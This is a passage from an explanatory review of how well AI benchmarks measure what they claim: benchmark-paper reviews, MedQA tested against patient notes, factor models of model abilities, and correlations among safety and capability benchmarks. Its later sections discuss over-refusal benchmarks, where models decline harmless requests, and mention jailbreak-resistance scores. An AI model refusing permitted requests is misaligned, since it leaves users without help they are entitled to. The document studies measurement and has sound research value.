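| A contested definition, among papers that gave one | 47.8% | .32 |
| Convenience sampling (using items because they are easy to get) | 27% or 39% | .12 |
| Evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% | .31 |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% | .22 |
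| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% | .61 |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | Not reported |

The first two rows imply that about 22% of the papers gave no definition and another 37% defined something that other people define differently. A contested definition can still be clear. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), blurs this distinction when it says that around half of the benchmarks measure abstract ideas "without clearly defining what those terms mean". Someone who builds a benchmark for harmlessness can't avoid a contested term, but can state which meaning the benchmark uses, as Wallach and colleagues recommend.

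The share of benchmarks that used convenience sampling is uncertain because the paper gives two totals. In the results, 12.3% of benchmarks relied only on convenience sampling and "another 27.0%" used it in part, which adds up to about 39%. In the recommendations, the total is 27%.

The missing statistics are probably the easiest fault for outsiders to repair. If a paper reports that one model got 620 of 1,000 questions right and another got 600, a reader can calculate a rough confidence interval for each score. An undefined term such as "reasoning" is harder to repair, because a reader can't work out what the authors meant by it.

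One result in the paper's appendix is more favourable to benchmark makers. The experts judged whether each reviewed paper's claims stayed within the scope of its own definition, and answered no for only 18 papers. The inflated claims that worry Salaudeen and colleagues may therefore come mostly from people who use the scores later, or from definitions that were too broad.

### How reliable the coding was

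Bean and colleagues report an average kappa of .52, which they call moderate consistency. But kappa was highest on easier questions, such as whether the benchmark is publicly available. The two experts agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper explicitly defined its phenomenon. They would have agreed about 66% of the time if each had said yes to 78% of the papers at random.

That shortfall could be due to chance, because so few papers were coded twice. Still, the 78% is only a rough figure. The experts seem to have lacked a shared idea of what counts as an explicit definition, a problem they also found in many benchmarks.

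### Eight recommendations, tried on GSM8K

Bean and colleagues turn their findings into eight recommendations, each with a short checklist, and try them out on GSM8K, a popular set of school maths word problems.

| Recommendation | What it involves | Their assessment of GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State what the term covers and leaves out, and score its parts separately | Clear that it uses school maths to test reasoning, but doesn't separate reading comprehension from logic |
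| Measure only the phenomenon | Control for other skills, such as following a strict answer format | Simple answer format, but arithmetic slips can hide good reasoning |
| Build a representative dataset | Sample systematically from the full range of tasks, check the items and vary their wording | Diverse prompts for the question writers and checks by people, but no reworded questions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Explain what comes from older tests and what has changed | All the questions were new |
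| Prepare for contamination | Check whether models have already seen the items, and keep some private | Needs a private set; models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind |
| Use statistics to compare models | Justify the sample size and report uncertainty | Large sample, with standard deviations over several runs |
| Analyse errors | Find out whether failures come from the phenomenon or from something else | None at first, though other researchers later classified the errors |
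| Justify validity | Explain why the tasks and scoring fit the definition, and discuss trade-offs | Explains how it improves on older maths sets, but not how school maths relates to logical reasoning in general |

An invented example shows why the second recommendation matters. Suppose model A solves 90% of a set of puzzles but uses the required answer format only 80% of the time, while model B solves 80% and uses the format 99% of the time. If the two skills are independent and only correctly formatted answers count, A scores 72% and B scores 79%, even though A solves more puzzles. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the format separately and letting models retry. For GSM8K, they would let a model answer with an expression such as 12 × 7 and have the scoring program calculate the result.

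Reused exams can also mislead, less obviously, by leaving out problems that models find hard. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. Language models have more trouble with large numbers, and a benchmark made only of AIME questions would not test this weakness.

Contamination can happen without anyone cheating. Researchers keep the training methods that raise scores on a popular benchmark, and over time those methods come to suit that benchmark in particular.

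Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally a valid measure of performance on school maths questions, but that claims about logical reasoning need more support. This seems right and matches Salaudeen and colleagues' distinction between a criterion and a construct. But Bean and colleagues set a lower standard for definitions here than Wallach and colleagues do. GSM8K's makers mostly describe their questions, and two people who read the description could still disagree about whether a right answer with a faulty step counts as reasoning.

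The checklist also has a gap. It asks benchmark makers to justify their test's relevance to real applications, which they could do in a paragraph, but it doesn't ask them to test whether the scores predict anything outside the benchmark. Few do so unprompted. In only 23 of the papers did the experts find a comparison between the benchmark's results and results from a more realistic setting. (They considered another 119 benchmarks realistic in themselves.)

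### What a review of papers can't show

A poorly documented benchmark may still measure well. The evidence that ImageNet scores predict success on other visual tasks, for example, came from later studies, so a reviewer who read only the original ImageNet paper would have missed it. A team can also write a careful definition and then build a test that doesn't fit it.

Some accounts of the review ignore this limit. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring what matters*, a web page about the project, that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters". *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". The review supports the weaker but still serious conclusion that the makers of nearly half of these benchmarks gave no evidence that the scores mean what the benchmark's name suggests.

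The review also gives obscure and famous benchmarks equal weight, and it leaves out those that companies release without peer review. Checking whether a particular benchmark measures well requires comparing its scores with something else. Another benchmark is a weak standard because, as Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, few if any have been validated themselves. Medicine has a better standard, because hospitals already keep records of real cases.

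### From exam questions to patient records

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison for MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from the American medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient and asks about the case, for example what the diagnosis is. People often conclude from high scores that a model has medical knowledge it could use in practice.

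For each question, the researchers searched the records of a large academic medical centre for about ten doctors' notes that mentioned the correct answer, either a drug or a diagnosis, in the assessment and plan. They removed the plan from each note and replaced the exam's description of a patient with the rest. The models then answered the original question about a real patient, choosing from the original options.

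This is evidence about predictive validity because the outcome is separate from the exam and closer to what a hospital cares about. If MedQA scores are a good guide to clinical use, models that do better on the exam should also do better on the notes. The table gives the results for seven models, all now old. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | MedQA | Patient notes | Notes matched to questions it got right | Notes matched to questions it got wrong |
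|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

A hospital that chose the model with the best exam score would have picked PMY MedLlama, which got 36% on the notes. Llama 3, second from last on the exam, got 48%. Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between exam and note scores as modest, but the rank correlation is about −.04, which is close to zero. With only seven models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −.77 to .74, so a strong correlation in either direction is still possible.

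Alaa and colleagues also examine individual questions. They find that a model's accuracy on notes matched to questions it had answered correctly is little better than its overall accuracy on notes, and conclude that a correct exam answer doesn't strongly predict success on similar real cases. This comparison understates the link, because the overall figure already includes the notes matched to correct answers. It is more informative to compare them with the notes matched to wrong answers. Let *m* be a model's MedQA accuracy, *r* its accuracy on all the notes, and *α* its accuracy on notes matched to questions it got right. If every question has the same number of notes, its accuracy on the remaining notes is

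*β = (r − mα) / (1 − m)*

For Orpomed, this is (0.24 − 0.49 × 0.38) / 0.51, or about 11%, compared with 38% after a correct exam answer. The gap is between 27 and 36 points for four of the seven models and about 3 points for GPT-4. So for most of these models, a correct exam answer was a useful sign that the model would get similar cases right, even though the total score didn't help choose between models.

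Part of that link may come from the design, because the notes came with the same question and options as the exam. A model that picked the same option whatever the patient's details would get both right or both wrong.

The notes are also an uncertain standard. A note that mentions a drug may concern a patient for whom the exam question makes little sense, and Alaa and colleagues concede that matching on the answer may not be the best way to find similar cases. GPT-4 often gave no answer to questions about the notes, and its score of 28% is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Without GPT-4, the rank correlation is still only about .12.

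Alaa and colleagues offer two explanations for why models do worse on real cases. The more plausible one is that real notes are full of irrelevant detail. A separate comparison of content supports this. Patient notes contained many more medical concepts than MedQA questions did, and MedQA favoured diagnosis over treatment. The other explanation, that real cases don't come with answer options, can't explain the drop here because the researchers kept the options.

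The experiment is best read as showing that hospitals can test a benchmark in this way. Alaa and colleagues propose that many hospitals do so on their own records and publish only the validation results, so that no patient data has to leave the hospital. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a later paper discussed below, cites the experiment as showing that high scores do not predict real-world performance, but a test of seven models at one medical centre cannot establish that.

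### Newer benchmarks

Neither study seems to have been directly replicated. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a modern version of the medical test. It defines the ability it aims to measure as evidence-based clinical reasoning, and tests ten recent models at three levels. On multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines, every model got at least 311 of 319 right. On written scenarios that stated the clinical question, the models earned between 29% and 66% of the available marks. On real laboratory reports, where they had to spot the problem themselves, they earned between 18% and 45%.

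Some of the marks required a model to name a source for its advice, and a model lost all the marks for a case if it made a single safety-critical error, so the drop doesn't mean that the models were wrong about most patients. But missing citations don't fully explain the drop, because the models also earned only 16% of the marks for recommendations. The models' guideline scores were nearly identical, so the study can't show whether those scores predict which model does best on real reports.

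Replacing exams with open-ended questions creates other measurement problems. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) found that some of the marking criteria doctors had written for a medical benchmark combined several requirements. For example, if a criterion requires a model to mention both a test and a follow-up visit, a model that mentions only the test gets no credit. Splitting such criteria and marking the same answers again changed scores by up to 15.9 percentage points on the affected conversations, but didn't change the six models' ranking.

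Outside medicine, *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) ran a stronger test of prediction. Evaluators often translate MMLU, an English multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to assess models in other languages. The researchers gave 29 models both translated MMLU and tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Strong models tend to do well on everything, so they checked whether the translated scores improved prediction after accounting for a model's size and its proficiency in the language.

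The translated scores clearly explained additional variation in four of seven comparisons. The evidence was marginal in two, and there was no significant gain in one. The best result was for Swedish entrance and licensing exams, where the translated scores explained a further 12.8% of the variation (95% interval 3.8% to 25.3%). The test with no significant gain covered facts about Sweden. It was also the only one with open-ended answers, so either the content or the format could be responsible.

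Benchmark makers seem to have begun using the advice. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a benchmark for finding legal texts, adopts Bean and colleagues' definition of construct validity and uses their points about sampling and scope to criticize earlier legal benchmarks. Individual cases don't show how common this is. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, identified 14,767 papers that introduced or updated tests of language models between January 2022 and August 2026. About three quarters of them appeared after 2024, the last year Bean and colleagues covered.

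Wang coded the design of these tests, not the evidence for their validity, but the designs have changed in ways that affect validity. Between the first eight months of 2024 and the same months of 2026, the share of tests that use a language model as a judge rose from 26% to 40%, while the share that use human judges fell from 10% to 5%. Bean and colleagues' figures may therefore understate the importance of checking the judge. Repeating their review on a few hundred random papers from 2026 would show whether the advice has had much effect, if the reviewers first agreed on what counts as a definition.

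## Do benchmarks measure separate abilities? Two statistical studies

Alaa and colleagues could compare exam scores with hospital records, but no such records exist for reasoning or bias. Researchers can still check whether reasoning benchmarks agree more closely with one another than with knowledge benchmarks, the convergent and discriminant pattern that Cronbach and Meehl looked for in their anxiety test. Two studies from 2026 looked for this pattern in large collections of scores. Both had to deal with the tendency of models that are good at one thing to be good at almost everything.

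The earlier study is Ryan Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, which appeared online in February. Kearns, who also worked on Bean and colleagues' review, tries to estimate models' abilities from their benchmark scores without mistaking a model's size for an ability.

### Factors behind the scores

Psychologists often use a factor model for this kind of problem. It treats each test score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved abilities, called factors, plus an error:

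*x = Lf + e*

Here *x* is the list of one AI model's benchmark scores, *f* is the list of its abilities, *L* is a table of weights called loadings, and *e* is the list of errors. Suppose all scores are in standard deviations above or below the average, and a logic benchmark has a loading of 0.8 on reasoning and 0.1 on knowledge. An AI model with a reasoning ability of 1 and a knowledge ability of −0.5 should score 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.75, give or take the error.

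Nobody can observe *f* or *L*, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the correlations among the scores. If two benchmarks depend on one factor, with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, their scores should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A benchmark may also be hard for reasons specific to it, such as confusing instructions. A factor model can assign that difficulty to the error term, *e*, and keep it out of the estimate of ability.

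Kearns reviews two earlier attempts to apply factor models to language models. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models, but the statistical fit was poor. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac tried to fit the benchmark results of 591 models to Cattell, Horn and Carroll's theory of human abilities, which Freiesleben recommends as a starting point, but they couldn't get an acceptable fit. They ended up with a general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, and a narrower one that combined reading, writing and specialist knowledge. This is some evidence against starting from the human theory, although most of their data came from one test, MMLU.

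Kearns's main objection to these studies is that they ignore model size. Larger language models, those with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside them), do better on most tests. If children aged 5 to 15 took spelling, arithmetic and running tests, their scores would correlate strongly because older children do better at all three, and a factor model would find a large general factor that mostly reflected age. This is less of a problem when testing adults, because no single known number predicts their scores on everything.

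### Scaling laws and their missing error term

Computer scientists have long made use of the effect of size. Their scaling laws predict how a model's performance improves as developers increase its parameters, training data and computation. For benchmark scores, which can't go above 100%, the predicted curve is S-shaped. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues replaced size in these formulas with a few estimated capabilities:

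*b ≈ σ(β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + β₃s₃ + α)*

Here *b* is the model's score on a benchmark, *s₁* to *s₃* are its three capabilities, and the *β*s and *α* are constants for that benchmark. The function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

To find the capabilities, Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted total of the scores that varies most from model to model, then the total that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. It has no error term, so if one benchmark's odd answer format lowers certain models' scores, the method treats the resulting differences as differences in capability, which may make predictions about other benchmarks worse. The first component, which explained about 80% of the variation in their data, is also likely to track model size, because size accounts for so much of that variation.

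### A model that includes both

Kearns combines the two approaches in what the thesis calls the structured capabilities model. It has two steps:

*f = w log n + ε*

*b′ = Lf + e*

In the first equation, *n* is the number of parameters and *w* contains one weight for each capability, so size can affect some capabilities more than others. The term *ε* is the part of a capability that size doesn't explain. Without it, every capability would be a multiple of the same number. The second equation is the factor model again, with its error term.

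The scores *b′* are transformed to allow for the S-shaped curve. Apart from two constants that shift and stretch the scale, the transformation is

*b′ = log[(b − c) / (1 − b)]*

where *c* is the score a model would get by guessing. With five answer options, *c* is 0.2. A rise from 60% to 65% then adds about 0.25 to *b′*, while a rise from 90% to 95% adds about 0.76. The second rise counts three times as much because gains are harder to achieve near the ceiling.

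The data came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, which publicly listed test results for freely downloadable models until it closed in March 2025. Kearns used 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice puzzles such as spotting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and tracking objects as people swap them. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of .64. After Kearns removed the part of the scores that model size could predict, the average fell to .48, so size explained some of the correlation but far from all of it.

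Kearns then estimated five factors with several versions of the model. The table shows how much of the tasks' shared variation the largest factors accounted for.

| Version | Includes size? | Allows for the S-shaped curve? | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factor model | No | No | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed scores only | No | Yes | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Structured capabilities model | Yes | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

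The table doesn't support the thesis's conclusion that including model size shows the dominant factor to be illusory. That factor had already split up when Kearns transformed the scores, and adding size changed almost nothing. The three large factors in the final model also still correlate with size. For the first two, those correlations alone would make the factors correlate with each other at roughly .46, so what they share may still reflect a general ability.

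The final model did better than the version without size on two standard measures that balance fit against complexity, but slightly worse on the measures of fit alone.

The three factors make some sense. The one that improves earliest as models get larger loads most heavily on simple tasks such as counting objects. The one that appears mainly in the largest models loads most heavily on tasks with many steps, and the third loads most heavily on sarcasm and humour. But Kearns named these patterns after seeing them, and acknowledges that a proper test would specify the abilities in advance.

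### Predicting a task left out

A useful estimate of ability should also predict results on tasks that were not used to make it. Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the 80% of models with the lowest scores on the omitted task to work out how scores on it depended on those capabilities, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The test is demanding because it requires extrapolating from weak models to strong ones.

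The average squared error, in units of the transformed scores, was 1.156 for the structured capabilities model, 1.473 for Ruan and colleagues' method and 3.561 for size alone. Both sets of capability estimates therefore contain useful information beyond size. It is much less certain that the new model is better than Ruan and colleagues' method. It did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but if each method were equally likely to do better on any task, the new model would do better on at least 12 about 18% of the time. Kearns reports that the difference is not statistically significant (*p* = .637).

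About 70% of the total advantage came from a single task, which involves working out when somebody could have visited a place. Without that task, the average errors would be 0.89 and 0.99. The sample also contains less independent evidence than its size suggests, because Kearns kept every model with complete results. Ilić and Gignac had cut an earlier version of the leaderboard from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones.

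The thesis shows how to test whether scores reflect separate abilities, and that the answer can depend on a technical choice such as how to scale the scores. It doesn't establish that general ability is an illusion. Model size and general ability can both explain the scores, just as age explains why ten-year-olds outperform six-year-olds at nearly everything, even though the ten-year-olds really are better. An evaluator should hold model size constant when testing whether a mathematics benchmark measures anything specific to mathematics, but not when choosing a model for many different jobs.

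### General ability in newer models

Developers rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, so *One Capability or Many?* used release dates instead. It analysed 96 versions of recent models (the same model at two effort settings counts as two versions) on 12 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation. Adjusting for release date reduced this to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the reduction ran from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the true reduction could be zero or very large.

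Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitated professional work or tasks with several steps and tools. They didn't form a separate factor under the rule the study had set in advance. But three factors predicted scores on a left-out economic benchmark slightly better than a simple average of the other scores did, explaining 81% of the variation rather than 77%. The three factors also predicted scores on most of the other benchmarks better. The advantage reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

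These results are compatible because, with 96 versions, a second factor has to be fairly large for the rule to distinguish it from chance, whereas a small amount of extra information can still improve a prediction. Failing to find a second factor is therefore weak evidence that only one ability exists. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Both studies took their scores from Artificial Analysis, so they don't independently confirm each other.

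### Safety scores that rise with capability

A dominant general ability is a particular problem for safety testing, because if a safety score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, a developer can report progress on safety just by training a larger model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for this problem in 26 chat models. They used principal component analysis to turn each model's results on 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, and compared the models' ranks on that score with their ranks on many safety benchmarks. The table gives some of the correlations. A higher safety score always means safer behaviour.

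| Benchmark | What the safety score is meant to reflect | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | .82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | .81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | .79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | .29 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −.67 |
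| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −.88 |

The ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of .68 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with general capability at least as strongly as two capability benchmarks typically did with each other. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined have this problem. They mention the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of thinking two things differ because they have different names.

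A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is invalid. Avoiding misconceptions requires knowledge, so scores on even a perfect measure of it might well rise with capability. But the correlation does make a higher score poor evidence that a developer's safety work succeeded. Ren and colleagues recommend that the makers of new safety benchmarks report how closely scores correlate with capability.

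They regard the WMDP benchmark as fairly safe from misuse because larger models do worse on it, so nobody could advertise size alone as an improvement. They are right about publicity, but a correlation of −.88 means that the benchmark ranks models in nearly the reverse order of a capability test, so as a measurement it adds little new information about how the models differ.

### Separating the construct from the method

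In September 2026, Desai and colleagues asked the broader question of whether benchmarks with the same label agree more with one another than with other benchmarks. Several members of the team, including Wallach, Chouldechova and Jacobs, also helped develop the frameworks in earlier sections.

Their approach comes from Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Researchers measure each of several constructs (traits) by each of several methods and put all the correlations in one table. Here is an invented example with two constructs and two methods.

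| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Bias, multiple choice | Reasoning, written answers | Bias, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | (.90) | | | |
| Bias, multiple choice | .30 | (.88) | | |
| Reasoning, written answers | .70 | .15 | (.85) | |
| Bias, written answers | .10 | .65 | .35 | (.86) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which should be the highest in the table, as Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains. The correlations of .70 and .65 are between measures of the same construct by different methods, and they are reassuringly high. The correlations of .10 and .15 are between measures that share neither construct nor method. Those of .30 and .35 are between different constructs measured by the same method, and they are slightly higher, so the method has some effect on the scores. If these were .80, the two multiple-choice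 tests would correlate more strongly with each other than with the written tests of the same constructs, and an evaluator would have to suspect that all four tests mostly measured how well models handle a format.

Existing benchmarks don't fill such a table neatly, because nobody designed them as a set. Desai and colleagues therefore gave benchmarks with similar stated aims the same label, then compared the average over all pairs that share a label with the average over all pairs that don't.

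They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and 39 for safety (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias). They then dropped eight benchmarks, leaving 48. Four of the eight no longer separated the best models from the middling ones. On the other four, the scores seemed to depend on whether models followed the answer format. One of these required single-word replies, although 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two-word answers such as "west north", and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

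### Labels and rankings

To compare two benchmarks, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which considers only the order of the models. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, and there are *n* models with no ties, the correlation is

*ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]*

If one benchmark ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, four models differ by one place. The squared differences add up to 4, so *ρ* = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings would give 1, and reversed rankings −1. Because *ρ* uses only ranks, it can compare an accuracy with a refusal rate, but a trivial gap in scores between two models counts as much as a huge one.

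Benchmarks with the same label usually agreed for capabilities but often didn't for safety. The average correlation within a label was 0.29 lower for safety than for capabilities, and many pairs of benchmarks for bias, refusal and safety detection had correlations that were close to zero or negative. A developer could therefore move up or down a ranking for "bias" by choosing another benchmark with the same label.

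Some of this disagreement may arise because scores can combine what a model knows with whether it agrees to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of 1,000 questions on WMDP, and the researchers counted each refusal as a wrong answer. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a model that lacks dangerous knowledge from one that declines to share it.

Apart from summarization, benchmarks with different capability labels correlated about as strongly as benchmarks with the same label. The two average correlations differed by less than 0.01. One could hardly tell from the correlations which benchmarks were labeled "reasoning" and which "knowledge".

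The test setup may have contributed to this. The researchers generally limited multiple-choice answers to five tokens and told models to reply with only a letter, so most models had no room to work through a law-school logic puzzle before answering. Reasoning might look more distinct if models could write out their steps, as people now usually let them do for hard problems.

### One trait or two?

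Total scores can hide differences between individual questions, so Desai and colleagues also used item response theory, a family of statistical models that predict each answer from a latent trait of the test-taker and properties of the question. The simplest version gives each question one property, its difficulty. The probability that model *m* answers question *i* correctly is

*P = 1 / (1 + exp[−(θₘ − bᵢ)])*

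where *θₘ* is the model's trait and *bᵢ* is the question's difficulty. A model with *θ* = 1 has a 73% chance on a question with *b* = 0, a 50% chance when *b* = 1 and a 27% chance when *b* = 2.

For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted this formula twice, first giving each model a single trait for both benchmarks and then a separate trait for each. Suppose a model has a trait of 2 on a reasoning benchmark and −1 on a refusal benchmark. For questions of difficulty 0, the formula with separate traits predicts 88% success on reasoning and 27% on refusal. With a single trait of 0.5, halfway between the two, it predicts 62% for both, which is much too low for reasoning and much too high for refusal. But if the model's traits on two benchmarks are 1.1 and 0.9, a single trait of 1 predicts almost as well as separate ones.

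The researchers hid 20% of the answers, fitted both versions to the rest and compared how well each predicted the hidden ones. They used AUC, a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the average gain in AUC from using two traits. This analysis covered the 37 benchmarks with suitable right-or-wrong scores.

| Pairs of benchmarks | Gain from two traits |
|---|---|
| Knowledge with knowledge | 0.002 |
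| Over-refusal with over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Reasoning with knowledge | 0.011 |
| Reasoning with reasoning | 0.016 |
| Refusal with refusal | 0.021 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

Using two traits helped less when a reasoning benchmark was paired with a knowledge benchmark than when two reasoning benchmarks were paired. Like the rankings, this result indicates that the reasoning and knowledge labels don't separate benchmarks by how models answer them. Among pairs with the same label, the average gain from using two traits was 0.032 for safety benchmarks and 0.012 for capability benchmarks.

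Refusal and over-refusal are the clearest exception. Models gain points on refusal benchmarks for declining harmful requests and lose points on over-refusal benchmarks for declining harmless ones. Models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other, with an average correlation of −.42, so a safety report needs both scores.

The gain of 0.062 is weaker evidence of two abilities than it seems. A single trait in this formula can only raise or lower both scores together. If models differed only in how cautious they were, caution would raise refusal scores and lower over-refusal scores, and describing them would still take two traits. Desai and colleagues reversed some scores to avoid this problem, but they mention doing so only for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The correlation of −.42 is more helpful because caution alone would probably push it closer to −1. Some models therefore do seem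 better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### The influence of format

To look for effects of method, Desai and colleagues tried to predict how strongly any two of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks would correlate. Their predictors were whether the two benchmarks had the same label and whether they had the same score format, which could be multiple choice, short answers that a program checked against a key, or longer answers that a language model judged. Both predictors mattered, but the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label. When the researchers divided the benchmarks only by whether a language model judged the answers, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the label had no positive effect.

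The last result rests on very little evidence. A language model assigned nine of the ten refusal scores and none of the reasoning or comprehension scores, so scoring format and ability label almost coincide. The evidence for telling their effects apart comes mostly from the one multiple-choice refusal test. That test grouped with the other multiple-choice benchmarks, which suggests that format matters. A firmer answer would require reasoning questions scored by a language model and several more refusal tests that are not.

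Bias benchmarks provide better evidence of a method effect because several of them produce separate scores for race and gender. Race and gender scores from the same benchmark agreed much more than gender scores from different benchmarks did, by 0.72 on average. If "gender bias" were a coherent property of models, the gender scores should agree across benchmarks. A model's apparent gender bias therefore depends heavily on which benchmark measures it.

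### What BBQ accuracy measures

BBQ is a widely used bias benchmark of short questions about social situations. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that it can't be determined from the text. A biased model might choose John, but so might one with poor reading comprehension.

Desai and colleagues calculated how closely BBQ accuracy follows each group of benchmarks:

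*relabelling statistic = mean |ρ| with reasoning benchmarks − mean |ρ| with other bias benchmarks*

The vertical bars mean that a strong negative correlation counts as much as a strong positive one. The result was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning than with bias. Among the model releases they checked, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. Readers of these releases could therefore mistake an improvement in reasoning for a reduction in bias.

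BBQ has ambiguous questions, like the one about the gym, and others in which the text supplies the answer. In Ren and colleagues' earlier results, scores on the second kind had a correlation of .77 with general capability, compared with −.37 for the ambiguous kind. Desai and colleagues averaged the two kinds, which may be the source of the problem. Reporting scores on the ambiguous questions separately would probably give a measure less tied to capability, though someone would still have to show that it measured bias.

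The relabelling statistic has a weakness because bias benchmarks agree so little with one another that almost any benchmark that follows capability would seem closer to reasoning than to them. The result for DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, is easier to interpret because its questions suggest a cause. The model is given details such as a person's age, race, gender and education, and predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. It scores badly if its predictions differ between groups, so a model that knows more about real inequality may appear more biased. The scores do correlate negatively with knowledge. The statistic for moving this benchmark from bias to knowledge was 0.14 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.24).

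### How much the correlations can show

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability, which could inflate BBQ's correlation with reasoning benchmarks. Suppose general ability correlates .60 with BBQ accuracy and .85 with accuracy on a reasoning benchmark. General ability alone would then produce a correlation of .60 × .85 = .51 between the two benchmarks, even if BBQ required no particular skill in reasoning. The study is therefore stronger evidence that BBQ accuracy measures bias poorly than that it measures reasoning. Since reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models so similarly, BBQ might correlate about as strongly with knowledge benchmarks.

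The researchers suggest subtracting the first principal component from every benchmark before comparing them. This might reveal more structure among the safety benchmarks. It probably wouldn't separate the reasoning benchmarks from the knowledge benchmarks, because the average correlation between benchmarks is practically the same within a capability label as across labels. Subtraction could separate them only if some of the benchmarks depended on general ability much more than others.

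The age of the models is less of a concern. The researchers repeated their main analyses separately on the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later. Eight of the nine results held in both groups, and the gap between capability and safety labels was wider among the newer models. The ninth result was in the same direction but less certain, because each group had only about half the models. Replacing the default judge on four benchmarks also made little difference.

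The parts of a construct may not need to correlate. Doctors give newborns an Apgar score, the sum of ratings for five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone. The total can be useful even if the signs don't rise and fall together. Safety may be similar, because a model can protect private data well and still give biased answers. Wallach and colleagues' measure of demeaning text is also this kind of total, because a system that often uses slurs isn't necessarily patronizing.

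This is a good defence of weak correlations between benchmarks for different parts of safety, but it is less convincing for two benchmarks that are both meant to measure social bias as a whole. Two doctors who score the same babies should rank them similarly, even if the five signs are only loosely related. If two bias benchmarks rank models in unrelated orders, each may measure a different part of bias, in which case its makers should say which part. Otherwise, at least one of them isn't measuring what its makers claim. The correlations don't show which is true, so someone has to read the questions and compare them with a definition of social bias.

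Checking a new benchmark in this way need not take much computing. The full study took about 1,050 hours on specialised chips, but Desai and colleagues have published every answer and score, so the maker of a new bias benchmark could run it on a few dozen of the same models before releasing it. This would show whether the benchmark ranks the models as other bias benchmarks do or merely repeats the order from a reasoning test.

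## From frameworks to reporting rules and official guidance

Most of the people behind the frameworks and studies above already cared about measurement. Other evaluators will probably need a reason to change their habits, such as a standard form or a legal duty. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) looks at how other industries made testing routine. Its ten authors include Wallach and Salaudeen, along with researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

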